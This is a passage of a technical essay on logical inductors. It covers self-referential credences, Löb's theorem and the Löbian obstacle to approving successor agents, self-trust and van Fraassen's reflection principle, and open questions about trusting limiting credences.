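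The remaining option is to bet on how often the sentences are true, but the unbiasedness theorem applies here because Γ proves or disproves every χ_n. As n grows, the proportion of true sentences among χ_1 to χ_n comes arbitrarily close to 80 per cent infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit is 80 per cent. The same is true if we count only the odd-numbered days, or any other infinite set of days that a fast program can pick out.

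The proportion does converge if the chosen days are far enough apart for a fast program to work out each verdict before the next price is due. In the long run, the price on those days is just below 80 cents four times in five, and no efficient trader can profit from predicting when. The prices still come from a deterministic program, so anyone with enough computing time could work out each one exactly.

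The algorithm that sets the prices shows roughly how this happens. It looks for a price at which the traders' combined orders almost cancel out. If too many of the sentences have been true, the buyers have made money. If they reinvest it, their larger orders push the balancing price slightly above 80 cents, which makes the next sentence false. If too few have been true, the sellers have made money, and their orders push the price the other way.

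### Exact self-knowledge is impossible

No logical inductor can satisfy a version of the introspection theorem without margins. That version would require the inductor to become nearly certain of "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" on the days when this is true, and nearly certain of its negation on all other days. But Γ proves that "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" is equivalent to χ_n, so the inductor's credences in the two sentences approach each other, and both tend to 0.8. On late enough days, the inductor is therefore not nearly certain of "P_n(χ_n) < 0.8" or of its negation.

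An inductor can be nearly certain that its credence in χ_n is between 79 and 81 per cent. It is also about 80 per cent confident that this credence is below 80 per cent.

The continuity condition on traders makes this compromise possible. If a trader could compare prices exactly, it could win every bet on χ_n, as with the earlier sentence about a price of 50 cents, so no logical inductor could exist.

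### A probability function that describes itself

Three years before the work on logical induction, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász reached a similar compromise by a different method. They were looking for a way around Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) summarises their result as showing that a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

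Let P be a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a language, and let the language also have a symbol for P. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, states the *reflection principle* that P satisfies. For every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P gave it less than 0.3, then by the principle P would assign probability 1 to having done so, and therefore to the sentence. If P gave it more than 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore 0 to the sentence. Both cases are contradictory, so P gives it exactly 0.3. The principle doesn't apply to the comparison between this probability and 0.3, because it requires a strict inequality and the two are equal.

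P is then certain that its probability for the sentence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and equally certain of any narrower range around 0.3. But it gives a 30 per cent chance that the probability is very slightly below 0.3, and a 70 per cent chance that it is at least 0.3. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one of the draft's authors says that P's statements about itself can be arbitrarily precise but not exact. The author compares this to programming, where relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers is unwise.

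A reader noticed that the draft's theorem, as first worded, covered only sentences that don't contain the symbol for P. That version is trivial, because a function that gives every sentence 0 or 1 can satisfy it. But the proof covered the whole language, including sentences like Yudkowsky's, which require P to take values between 0 and 1.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that such a function exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, but their proof does not give a way to compute it. No coherent function over PA is computable in any case. A logical inductor is computable, but it satisfies the principle only approximately, with errors that shrink over time.

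P can also satisfy the reflection principle without being able to believe that it does. The principle is a statement about P in an outside language, but it also has an inner version in P's own language. The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* explains that a function can satisfy the outer principle and be certain of its own coherence. By the result in the post's title, such a function must assign probability 0 to the inner principle.

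Philosophers have also tried restating the introspection principle. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) argues that the principle should use a truth predicate: if it is *true* that φ has a certain probability, then that fact has probability 1. In theories of this type, liar-like sentences can lack a truth value, and the principle then places no constraint on them. Christiano and his co-authors objected to the general strategy of leaving sentences undefined, because there is no limit to how many end up undefined and the language cannot express which ones. By contrast, a logical inductor assigns a probability to each of these sentences.

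### Whiteley's sentence

Yudkowsky's example is a probabilistic version of a sentence that the philosopher C. H. Whiteley used against Lucas. In his reply, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), Whiteley objects to using what looks like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" to settle whether minds are machines, but he does not defend the view that they are.

The sentence is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it and remains consistent, it is false, because he has just done what it says he can't. If he can't assert it without contradicting himself, it is a truth that anyone else can easily assert but he can't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as evidence that people have limitations like those Lucas found in machines. It adds that Douglas Hofstadter argued similarly in 1981, and that Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him in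 1990.

Lucas could reply that "consistently assert" is too vague for the sentence to be clearly true or false, whereas a Gödel sentence is a precise statement about numbers. The brain-scanner example avoids some of this vagueness. If a person has a definite degree of belief at 10 a.m., the claim in that example is either true or false, and she can't be both confident and right about it, although someone else who reads the scanner can. Similarly, an inductor can't get χ_n right on day n, but an outsider with enough computing time can.

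So an outsider who can recognise a truth that a machine misses needn't be a different kind of thing, since the same happens between two people or two machines. This doesn't refute Lucas's main claim, which is that he can assert the Gödel sentence of any consistent machine offered as a model of him. If he could, he would differ from each of those machines even if he had blind spots of his own. Whiteley's sentence shows that Lucas has a blind spot, but it gives no reason to think he shares the machine's. Lucas still has to show that he can recognise the machine's consistency.

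### Accurate introspection about inaccurate beliefs

The introspection theorem also applies when φ_n is the same sentence every day, such as Con(PA). An inductor that settles on 99 per cent for Con(PA) becomes nearly certain that its credence is between 98 and 100 per cent, and one that settles on 1 per cent becomes nearly certain that its credence is between 0 and 2 per cent. Both are right about their own credences, but the second is also almost certain that PA is inconsistent, which is false if PA is sound.

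Traders can correct an inductor that misreports its credence in Con(PA), because the deductive process eventually lists what the credence was on each day. The process never lists Con(PA) or its negation, so traders can't correct the credence itself in this way. Knowing what one believes is also much easier than having good grounds for believing it. A program could give every statement about prime numbers a credence of one half and report these credences perfectly, even though they would reflect no information about primes.

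## Does it trust its future beliefs?

A logical inductor expects its credences tomorrow to be the same, on average, as today's. It also treats its own later confidence in a sentence as a reason to believe the sentence now. By contrast, Löb's theorem (1955) implies that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the theory proves it.

### Why a theory cannot endorse all its own proofs

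A theory would endorse its own proofs if, for every sentence φ, it proved "if Prov(φ), then φ". This amounts to accepting that whatever it proves is true. *Löb's theorem* shows how little of this a theory can have. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, gives it in this form:

Γ proves "if Prov(φ), then φ" if and only if Γ proves φ.

So Γ proves "if Prov(φ), then φ" only when it also proves φ. A theory that proved this implication for every φ would prove "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and from that every other sentence. Since "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is another way of stating Con(Γ), this argument also proves the second incompleteness theorem.

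The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which Γ proves "L if and only if (if Prov(L), then φ)".
2. Γ can reason as follows. If L is provable, then so is "if Prov(L), then φ". But whatever is provable is provably provable, so Prov(L) is provable too, and therefore φ is. Γ thus proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(φ)".
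3. Suppose that Γ also proves "if Prov(φ), then φ". Together with step 2, this gives "if Prov(L), then φ", which is equivalent to L. So Γ proves L.
4. Since Γ proves L, it also proves Prov(L). By step 3, it proves φ.

The argument works for any φ, including a false one. Step 3 relies on the theory's trust in its own proofs, and without that trust Γ cannot get past step 2. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that human mathematicians nevertheless manage to trust their future reasoning fairly well most of the time.

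### The problem of approving a successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pointed out that Löb's theorem creates a problem for a machine that can replace itself with an improved version. Suppose a machine takes an action only if Γ proves that the action is safe, and it designs a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Before switching the successor on, the machine needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe.

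The machine can prove that the successor will act only on proofs from Γ. To conclude that the actions will be safe, it also needs "if Γ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, Γ proves this only for actions that it proves safe. The machine would therefore have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which is the work it was meant to delegate. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the *Löbian obstacle*.

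Any solution has to allow for a successor whose choices the machine can't foresee. The machine's trust must come from general facts about how the successor reasons, not from a prediction of what it will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this requirement, the *Vingean principle*, to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

The machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose we start with PA and form each new theory by adding to the previous one every sentence of the form "if the previous theory proves φ, then φ". A machine that uses the tenth theory can endorse the proofs of a successor that uses the ninth, which can endorse those of a successor that uses the eighth. But each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of the machine's goal.

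### Today's credence is the average of tomorrow's

A detective thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that tomorrow's laboratory report will raise her credence that Miss Scarlet is the murderer to 0.9, and a 70 per cent chance that it will lower it to 0.2. Her credence today should then be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If a person expects her credence in a claim to be lower, on average, in the future than it is now, she is expecting evidence against her own opinion and ignoring it. The ordinary laws of probability guarantee that her current credence equals the average she expects to have later, as long as she changes her beliefs only by conditioning on evidence. A logical inductor also changes its credences by calculating for longer, so those laws aren't enough, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove the corresponding result for it separately.

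Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as day 2n or day 2^n. (The formal requirement is that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), which lets a trader recognise the day when it comes.) Let E_n stand for the inductor's estimate of a quantity on day n, and let ≈ mean that the difference between two numbers tends to 0 as n grows. For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n, the *no expected net update* theorem states that

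P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)").

In words, the credence on day n approaches the inductor's estimate, on day n, of what its credence will be on day f(n). The theorem on *expected future expectations* extends this to any quantity X_n between 0 and 1 that Γ can define, such as the output of a long calculation:

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)").

The inductor forms these estimates the same way it estimates its present credences, by averaging its credences in sentences about thresholds. For example, it might use the ten sentences "the later credence is above 0", "above 0.1" and so on up to "above 0.9". If it thinks the later credence has a 30 per cent chance of being 0.9 and will otherwise be 0.2, it gives credence 1 to the first two sentences, 0.3 to the next seven and 0 to the last. The average is (2 + 2.1)/10 = 0.41.

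The theorem holds because a trader could exploit the inductor's prices if they kept violating it. Suppose φ_n costs 30 cents on day n, while a tenth of a share in each of the ten threshold sentences costs 41 cents in total. The trader buys one share of φ_n and sells the bundle, which leaves it with 11 cents. On day f(n), the inductor has roughly accurate beliefs about its current credence in φ_n, so the bundle and the share cost about the same. The trader sells the share, buys back the bundle, and keeps the 11 cents, apart from a rounding error that disappears as the thresholds get closer together.

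This trader closes its position at the later prices, so it doesn't need the deductive process to prove or disprove φ_n. The theorem therefore covers independent sentences, which the calibration theorems do not. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate credences. An inductor whose credence in Con(PA) settled at 1 per cent would correctly expect it to stay there.

### Later confidence as a reason to believe

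An inductor's current credence can equal the average of the later credences it expects, even if it doesn't trust them. Suppose its credence in φ is 0.41, and it expects its later credence to be 0.9 with probability 0.3 or 0.2 with probability 0.7. It could assign φ a probability of 0.2 if its later credence is 0.9, and 0.5 if its later credence is 0.2. The average is still 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41, but this inductor would treat its later confidence in φ as evidence that φ is false.

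The *self-trust* theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that

credence now in φ, given that the later credence in φ is above p, is at least about p.

The exact statement uses a weight α_n that depends on the later credence. The weight is 0 if P_f(n)(φ_n) is at most p_n, rises steadily as the credence goes from p_n to p_n + δ_n, and is 1 above that. Fast programs must be able to compute the thresholds p_n and the positive widths δ_n, though the thresholds may also depend continuously on the prices. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Then

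E_n("1(φ_n) · α_n") ≳ p_n · E_n("α_n"),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0.

In the example, let the threshold be 0.85 and the width 0.02. The weight is 1 if the later credence is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.2, so its expected value is 0.3. The theorem then requires the inductor to assign a probability of at least 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255 to φ being true and the later credence being high. The distrustful inductor assigns this only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

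If the expected weight tends to 0, both sides of the inequality do too, so the theorem doesn't constrain how an inductor would respond to later opinions that it is almost sure it will never hold.

This kind of trust makes it worthwhile to delay decisions. Suppose the inductor's credences guide an agent that can buy one share of φ for 50 cents, either today or on the later day. At a credence of 0.41, buying today would lose 9 cents on average, so the agent declines. If it waits, it will buy only if its credence has risen to 0.9, which has probability 0.3. An agent that trusts its later self expects the share to be worth 90 cents in that case, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 40 = 12 cents. The distrustful agent expects the share to be worth only 20 cents in the same case, so it expects to lose 0.3 × 30 = 9 cents on average by waiting, and would pay to prevent its later self from betting.

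### Why the threshold is gradual

The theorem would be false if it replaced the gradual weight with the simpler test of whether the later credence is at least p. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sentence φ_n that means "my credence in this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5".

φ_n is the sentence "my credence in φ_n on day f(n) is less than 0.5". As with other liar-type sentences, the inductor's credence in φ_n on day f(n) approaches 0.5, and by the no expected net update theorem, so does its credence on day n. The inductor therefore also gives about 0.5 to the negation of φ_n, which is the claim that its later credence will be at least 0.5. A sharp version of self-trust would require its credence in "φ_n, and my later credence in φ_n is at least 0.5" to be at least about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the two halves of this sentence contradict each other, so Γ refutes it for every n,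 and the inductor's credence in it tends to 0.

The problem disappears if the weight rises gradually, for example from 0 at a later credence of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51. The later credence will be so close to 0.5 that the weight is about one half whether φ_n turns out true or false. The left side of the inequality is then about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is greater than the right side, about 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245, as the theorem requires.

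An inductor can therefore disagree with its future self about paradoxical sentences. Given that its later credence in φ_n will be *exactly* 0.5, it is nearly certain that φ_n is false, but given only that the later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ_n a probability of about 0.5.

### A Löb-style sentence about credence

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Löb's proof uses the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss a similar sentence about credence, but we can use their theorems to check that it does not force a logical inductor into false beliefs.

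Let ψ be a sentence that Γ refutes, such as 0 = 1. For each day n, let λ_n be the sentence "if the inductor's credence in this sentence on day n is at least 0.9, then ψ".

Coherent credences in "if A, then B" and in A can add up to at most 1 plus the credence in B. If the inductor gave λ_n a credence of 0.9 and were certain that it did so, its credence in ψ would have to be at least 0.9 + 1 − 1 = 0.9, and it would be confident that 0 = 1.

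Since Γ refutes ψ, it proves that λ_n is true exactly when P_n(λ_n) is below 0.9. So λ_n is a liar-type sentence, and the credence in it tends to 0.9. The credence in "P_n(λ_n) is at least 0.9" tends to 0.1, because it is equivalent to the negation of λ_n. The lower bound on the credence in ψ is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, so nothing forces the inductor to believe ψ. Löb's argument needs a theory that can always verify that it has proved L. An inductor can't always determine whether its credence has reached a threshold, and in this case its credence stays too close to the threshold for it to do so.

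The sentence is equally harmless if ψ is independent. Suppose the credence in ψ tends to q, and replace 0.9 by any rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The credence in λ_n then tends to the larger of p and q. It can't stay below p, because λ_n would then be provable, or below q, because ψ implies λ_n. If it stayed clearly above p, Γ would prove λ_n equivalent to ψ, so the credence would have to be close to q. The sentence "if my credence in this reaches 0.9, then PA is consistent" can't make an inductor more confident of Con(PA).

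### Van Fraassen's principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's present beliefs must agree with her future ones in the following way:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) = r) = r.

This is his *reflection principle*. He argued that if a person violates it, a bookmaker who knows her beliefs can make a Dutch book against her, with some bets now and others later.

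The standard counterexamples involve a person who has good reason not to trust her later beliefs. In 1991, David Christensen imagined someone who has taken a drug that will make her confident that she can fly. She expects to believe this in an hour, but she shouldn't believe it now. In William Talbott's example from the same year, a person who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner is certain of what she ate, but knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will have to guess from how often she eats spaghetti. She has no reason to be less certain tonight. A bookmaker could profit from the difference between her current and later opinions, but Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker could also profit from a disagreement between two people, and that doesn't make either of them irrational.

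A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version of van Fraassen's principle. For any weight w between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to the later day, in a way that a fast program can write out, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E_n("X_n · w_f(n)") ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n) · w_f(n)").

If X_n is 1 when φ_n is true and 0 when it is false, and the weight selects cases where the later credence in φ_n is near r, then the current credence in φ_n given those cases is also near r. The weights must be continuous because liar-type sentences are counterexamples to the exact principle.

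The definition of an inductor rules out drugs and forgetting as counterexamples. Each list of theorems includes every theorem on the earlier lists, so the inductor never loses a proof. If a program gave every sentence a credence of 0 on every thousandth day, a trader could buy shares of "1+1=2" for nothing on those days, so the program would not be an inductor. An inductor can still have a single bad day, and the self-trust theorem doesn't guarantee anything about any particular day.

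So the theorem shows that an inductor comes to trust the later output of a specific program, the one whose code appears in the sentences about its credences. It does not show that a thinker who might be drugged should trust her future beliefs. If a physical computer runs the program, a memory failure may cause it to display something other than P_f(n). Whether to trust the display is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

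### How much of the successor problem does this solve?

A machine that reasons by logical induction can trust its later self in a way that a machine that reasons only by proof cannot. It can do this without predicting its later credences, as the Vingean principle requires. Its trust also doesn't end after a certain number of generations, because the theorem holds for f(f(n)) as well as for f(n). The inductor on day n therefore trusts the more distant credences directly, though it may take longer to learn to do so.

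But this trust covers only later stages of the same inductor. Two inductors over PA could settle on credences of 0.1 and 99.9 per cent in Goodstein's theorem. If the first works out the second's credences from its program, it becomes nearly certain that the second is confident of the theorem, but its own credence stays at 0.1 per cent. The criterion therefore does not guarantee that one inductor will trust another, even if both receive the same theorems.

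Approving a successor is also a decision, whereas logical induction is a theory of belief. Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts its later self if it would prefer not to modify that self when given the chance. They study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for 10 dollars, and on tails it gives the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent pays on heads because committing to pay gains it 45 dollars on average.

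In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not, for example, on the programming language it uses. But this agent has already made every choice, so it has no unpredictable later self to trust.

In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately, when it needs it, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and it would have done better to modify itself beforehand. But Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions,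 an agent of this version never strictly prefers to modify itself either. The agent has to know that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what they will be.

Some of the assumptions are very strong. One rules out coordination failures like the one with the buttons. Another allows each modification to change the agent's response to only one observation. A third requires the agent to know or overestimate the value of its best later action without knowing which action it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it.

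Demski and colleagues hope that logical induction can replace this perfect foresight with something more realistic, but find that it lacks several things the decision theory needs. An inductor's early credences can be almost anything, so an agent that honours the commitments its early self would have made may be following nonsense. The agent would also have to assign probabilities to complete descriptions of its possible future credences, and these descriptions are much longer than any sentence it has considered so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to deal with this second problem, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would give a more realistic theorem.

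Later work has weakened the assumption about foresight. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent's estimate fall short by ε and shows that its preference for modifying itself is then at most ε. If the agent learns from repeated choices under suitable conditions, the average error tends to 0. The result still requires a modified agent to use the same inductor as the original. In working notes posted online, abramdemski (2025) describes another approach, suggested by Garrabrant, in which the agent's separate selves communicate, though the first proof sketch was wrong.

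Demski has since turned to trust between different inductors. In *Abram Demski*, a profile for a research training programme, Demski describes a project in which one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. The 2026 post *what comes with cheap math* reports on work of this kind, which adapts a theory of deference from *Deference Done Better* (2021). In that paper, Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that a condition much like self-trust, extended from sentences to all quantities, holds exactly when a person would rather base every decision on an expert's opinions than on her own.

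The post's author used Claude to develop the proofs and check them in the proof checker Lean, and several times found that a checked theorem was much weaker than its informal description. The model leaves out the considerations that motivate updateless decision theory and self-fulfilling prophecies, where an expert's opinion affects whether it is true.

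## Can it recognise that its own method is sound?

An inductor comes to trust the credences it will have on any date that a program can calculate. No one yet knows whether an inductor can also trust the credences it will finally settle on. In the simplest attempt to build one that does, the inductor's doubt about the axioms leads it to doubt its own method.

An inductor's "own soundness" could mean any of four things:

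- its axioms are consistent;
- its axioms are true;
- its later credences are accurate;
- its program really satisfies the logical induction criterion and has the properties that are supposed to follow.

An inductor over PA never becomes certain that its axioms are consistent, because its limiting credence in Con(PA) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

A logical inductor becomes certain of each axiom separately, but it has no single sentence stating that all of them are true. Tarski's theorem rules out such a sentence, and *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the theorem to any system that reasons in the language of arithmetic. PA can still use partial truth definitions to express, for each level of complexity k, the sentence T_k, "every theorem of PA up to complexity k is true". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove 0 = 1, so T_k implies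 Con(PA), and the limiting credence in T_k can't exceed that in Con(PA). If PA is sound, uniform non-dogmatism also keeps the limiting credences in the T_k above a single positive number that doesn't depend on k.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish an inductor's "finitary" trust in its deductive process from its trust in its reasoning as a whole, including what it has concluded without proof. The self-trust theorem shows that an inductor has the broader kind of trust in its credences at computable future dates, but this trust doesn't make those credences accurate.

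### Can it trust its final credences?

A proof that the program satisfies the criterion would not be enough to show that its credences are any good. Suppose PA were inconsistent. The deductive process would eventually list a contradiction, and from then on there would be no plausible worlds. A trader's net worth would be defined on only finitely many days, so it could not grow without limit. No trader could exploit the prices, so any computable sequence of prices would satisfy the criterion. The properties that make the criterion useful, such as convergence and coherence, have been proved only for consistent theories.

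Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, therefore asked directly about the final credences: is there an inductor over PA with both of these properties for every sentence φ?

1. PA proves that the limiting credence P_∞(φ) exists and is between 0 and 1.
2. E_n("P_∞(φ)") ≈ P_n(φ). In words, the inductor's estimate of its final credence approaches its present credence.

The theorem about later credences doesn't establish the second property, because it covers only days that a program can calculate, and P_∞ isn't the credence on any particular day.

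One can easily get the first property by adding an instruction to the standard algorithm that sets every credence to 0 forever if the list of theorems ever turns out to be contradictory. If PA is consistent, the program never carries out this instruction, and its credences are those of the original algorithm. But PA can now prove that the limit exists, because either PA is consistent and the usual convergence proof applies, or PA is inconsistent and the limit is 0.

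The second property then fails even for "0 = 0". PA proves that the final credence in this sentence is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so the inductor's estimate of that final credence converges to its limiting credence in Con(PA). If that limit is 0.7, the inductor eventually estimates its final credence in "0 = 0" at about 0.7, even though it is almost certain that 0 = 0. Its estimate of its credence on day 2n, or on any other computable date, still approaches 1.

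Changing the 0 in the instruction to another number doesn't help. If the program set every credence to 1, the estimate for "0 = 0" would be right, but the estimate for "0 = 1" would approach 30 per cent instead of 0. To handle both sentences properly, a program has to keep distinguishing between them after it finds a contradiction.

### The attempted repairs

Garrabrant suggested a deductive process that adds a sentence only if it doesn't contradict the earlier ones. A commenter worked out a version that stops taking theorems from PA if the list of theorems becomes contradictory. From then on, it adds the alphabetically first sentence compatible with the list so far. PA proves that this process always describes some consistent theory, in the limited sense that no contradiction follows by "and", "or" and "not" alone. If PA is consistent, that theory is PA. If PA is inconsistent, the theory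 is arbitrary but complete. The credences converge in either case, and PA can prove this.

To get the second property, the commenter argued that PA proves, for all but finitely many days n, that the credence in φ on day n is within ε of its limit. Provability induction would then make the inductor nearly certain of this on every late enough day. The commenter later withdrew the step as false. A modified proof worked for PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" added. The commenter took this as a sign that the construction was broken.

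PA proves that *some* day exists after which the credence stays within ε of its limit, but the step fails because PA need not prove this of any particular day. Suppose that for every sentence φ, PA did prove of some particular day that the credence in φ was then within 0.1 of its limit. A program could search for such a proof and run the inductor up to that day. If PA is sound, the credence would be at least 0.9 for every theorem and at most 0.1 for every sentence that PA refutes. The program would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

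The commenter had also tried freezing the credences on the day a contradiction appears. If PA is inconsistent, the final credences are then those of some later day. The theorem that an inductor trusts its later credences covers only computable dates, however. If PA is in fact consistent, it proves for each such date that no contradiction has appeared by then. By provability induction the inductor therefore expects none by any computable date, and the theorem doesn't apply to the day of the freeze.

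One positive result came out of this. For any later day f(n) of the usual kind, the commenter argued that

E_n("P_f(n)(φ)", given Con(PA)) ≈ P_n(φ).

Learning that PA is consistent, or that it is inconsistent, would not change the inductor's estimate of what it will believe about φ on day f(n). For a fixed sentence φ, the argument is short. The credence in φ converges, so the credences on days n and f(n) differ by less than any given ε once n is large enough. PA proves each of these comparisons, since the credences can be computed by running the inductor's program, and by provability induction the inductor becomes nearly certain of them. It remains nearly certain after conditioning on Con(PA) or on its negation, because neither has a limiting credence of 0.

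This argument works because a finite calculation can compare the credences on two given days. It can't establish trust in the final credences, because no finite calculation compares a credence with its limit. The discussion, *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, ended with that commenter's two replies, and no later answer seems to have appeared.

### An inductor with a false axiom

Lucas's worry about a machine that adopts the negation of its own Gödel sentence applies to logical inductors too. Suppose PA is consistent, and let Γ be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Then Γ is also consistent, so there is a logical inductor over Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss this inductor, but all their theorems apply to it.

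The inductor becomes certain that PA is inconsistent, because this is an axiom of its theory Γ. It therefore also becomes certain that Γ is inconsistent, which is false. An inductor over PA, by contrast, keeps some credence in the consistency of its axioms.

Although the inductor is sure that a contradiction exists, it is also sure that no search will find one within any time limit that a program can calculate. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For each n, Γ can prove, by checking every proof of up to f(n) symbols, that none derives a contradiction from PA. By provability induction, the inductor is nearly certain of this by day n, once n is large enough. The same holds for proofs from Γ.

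None of the standards discussed so far reveals the mistake. The calibration theorems score a sentence by whether Γ proves it, so this inductor scores perfectly on the infinitely many false sentences of the form "PA is inconsistent, and n + 1 = 1 + n". Its introspection is accurate, and it trusts its later credences, which will agree with its present ones. No trader can profit from its error, since no plausible world makes the axiom false.

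If we add Garrabrant's instruction about contradictions, Γ proves that the program will one day set every credence to 0, because Γ proves its own inconsistency. The inductor therefore becomes certain that its final credence in "0 = 0" will be 0, even though it also becomes certain that 0 = 0. Its estimate of that credence on every computable date still approaches 1.

Conditioning any inductor over PA on the inconsistency of PA gives an inductor over Γ. If the original inductor's limiting credence in Con(PA) is 70 per cent, its limiting credences are a weighted average of those of two inductors, with 70 per cent of the weight on one that takes Con(PA) as an axiom and 30 per cent on one that takes the negation. Both of these inductors satisfy the criterion for their own axioms.

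### No guarantee for any particular day

Even with true axioms, the criterion doesn't guarantee anything about an inductor's beliefs on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that an inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its credences on day 23 were ruined.

If a trader could exploit the prices in this damaged version, another trader could exploit the original. The second trader would place the same orders as the first on every day except day 23, when it would place none. To work out those orders, it would act as if all the prices on day 23 had been 0. The two traders' net worths would differ only by what the first gained or lost on day 23, and a single day's orders can gain or lose only a limited amount. So the second trader's winnings would also have no upper limit, which is impossible if the original is an inductor.

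The same reasoning covers any finite number of days. One could replace an inductor's first billion days of credences with nonsense, and it would still be an inductor. So neither a person nor the inductor itself can determine from a finite record of credences whether a program is an inductor.

It would help to know when the credences become reliable, but no program can calculate this in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε and name a day such that, if φ is a theorem, its credence stays above 1 − ε from then on. Another program could then find out whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

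- a search for a proof of φ;
- a search for a whole number b and a day n, later than the day named for the margin 1/b, on which the credence in φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the other search never does. If φ isn't a theorem, there is no proof to find, but by non-dogmatism φ's limiting credence is below 1, so the other search succeeds. The program would therefore correctly decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory like PA.

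The standard algorithm does limit how often a trader can profit from its mistakes. The kth trader in its list, with a budget of b dollars, can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead, because its winnings after the firm's scaling can't exceed 3 dollars. Suppose the trader who buys underpriced theorems were twentieth in the list and had a budget of one dollar. It could win at most about 6.3 million dollars, or about 63 million bets at 10 cents each. But it has to wait for a proof before placing its next bet, and the proof may take any length of time, so the limit on completed bets gives no date by which the mistakes will stop.

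Another open question is how quickly an inductor's credences can converge for a given amount of computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that even the running time of their algorithm depends on the order in which it lists traders and rational numbers.

### Is a human reasoner better placed?

The theorems depend on several assumptions that the inductor does not check, so the mathematician applying them has to supply these herself. Γ must be consistent, and the deductive process must rule out exactly the worlds that Γ rules out. The results about self-knowledge also require Γ to be strong enough to describe programs. For the credences to be accurate about the ordinary numbers, Γ must be sound as well.

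Her position is similar in some ways. If she is 95 per cent confident that PA is consistent, the convergence proof by itself supports no more than 95 per cent confidence that an inductor over PA converges. She can prove Con(PA) from stronger axioms, but then she relies on those axioms. She has no formula for when her mathematical opinions will become reliable, either. She trusts her future reasoning because of her track record, and an inductor relies on track records too. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) classes an inductor's reasoning as inductive because the inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

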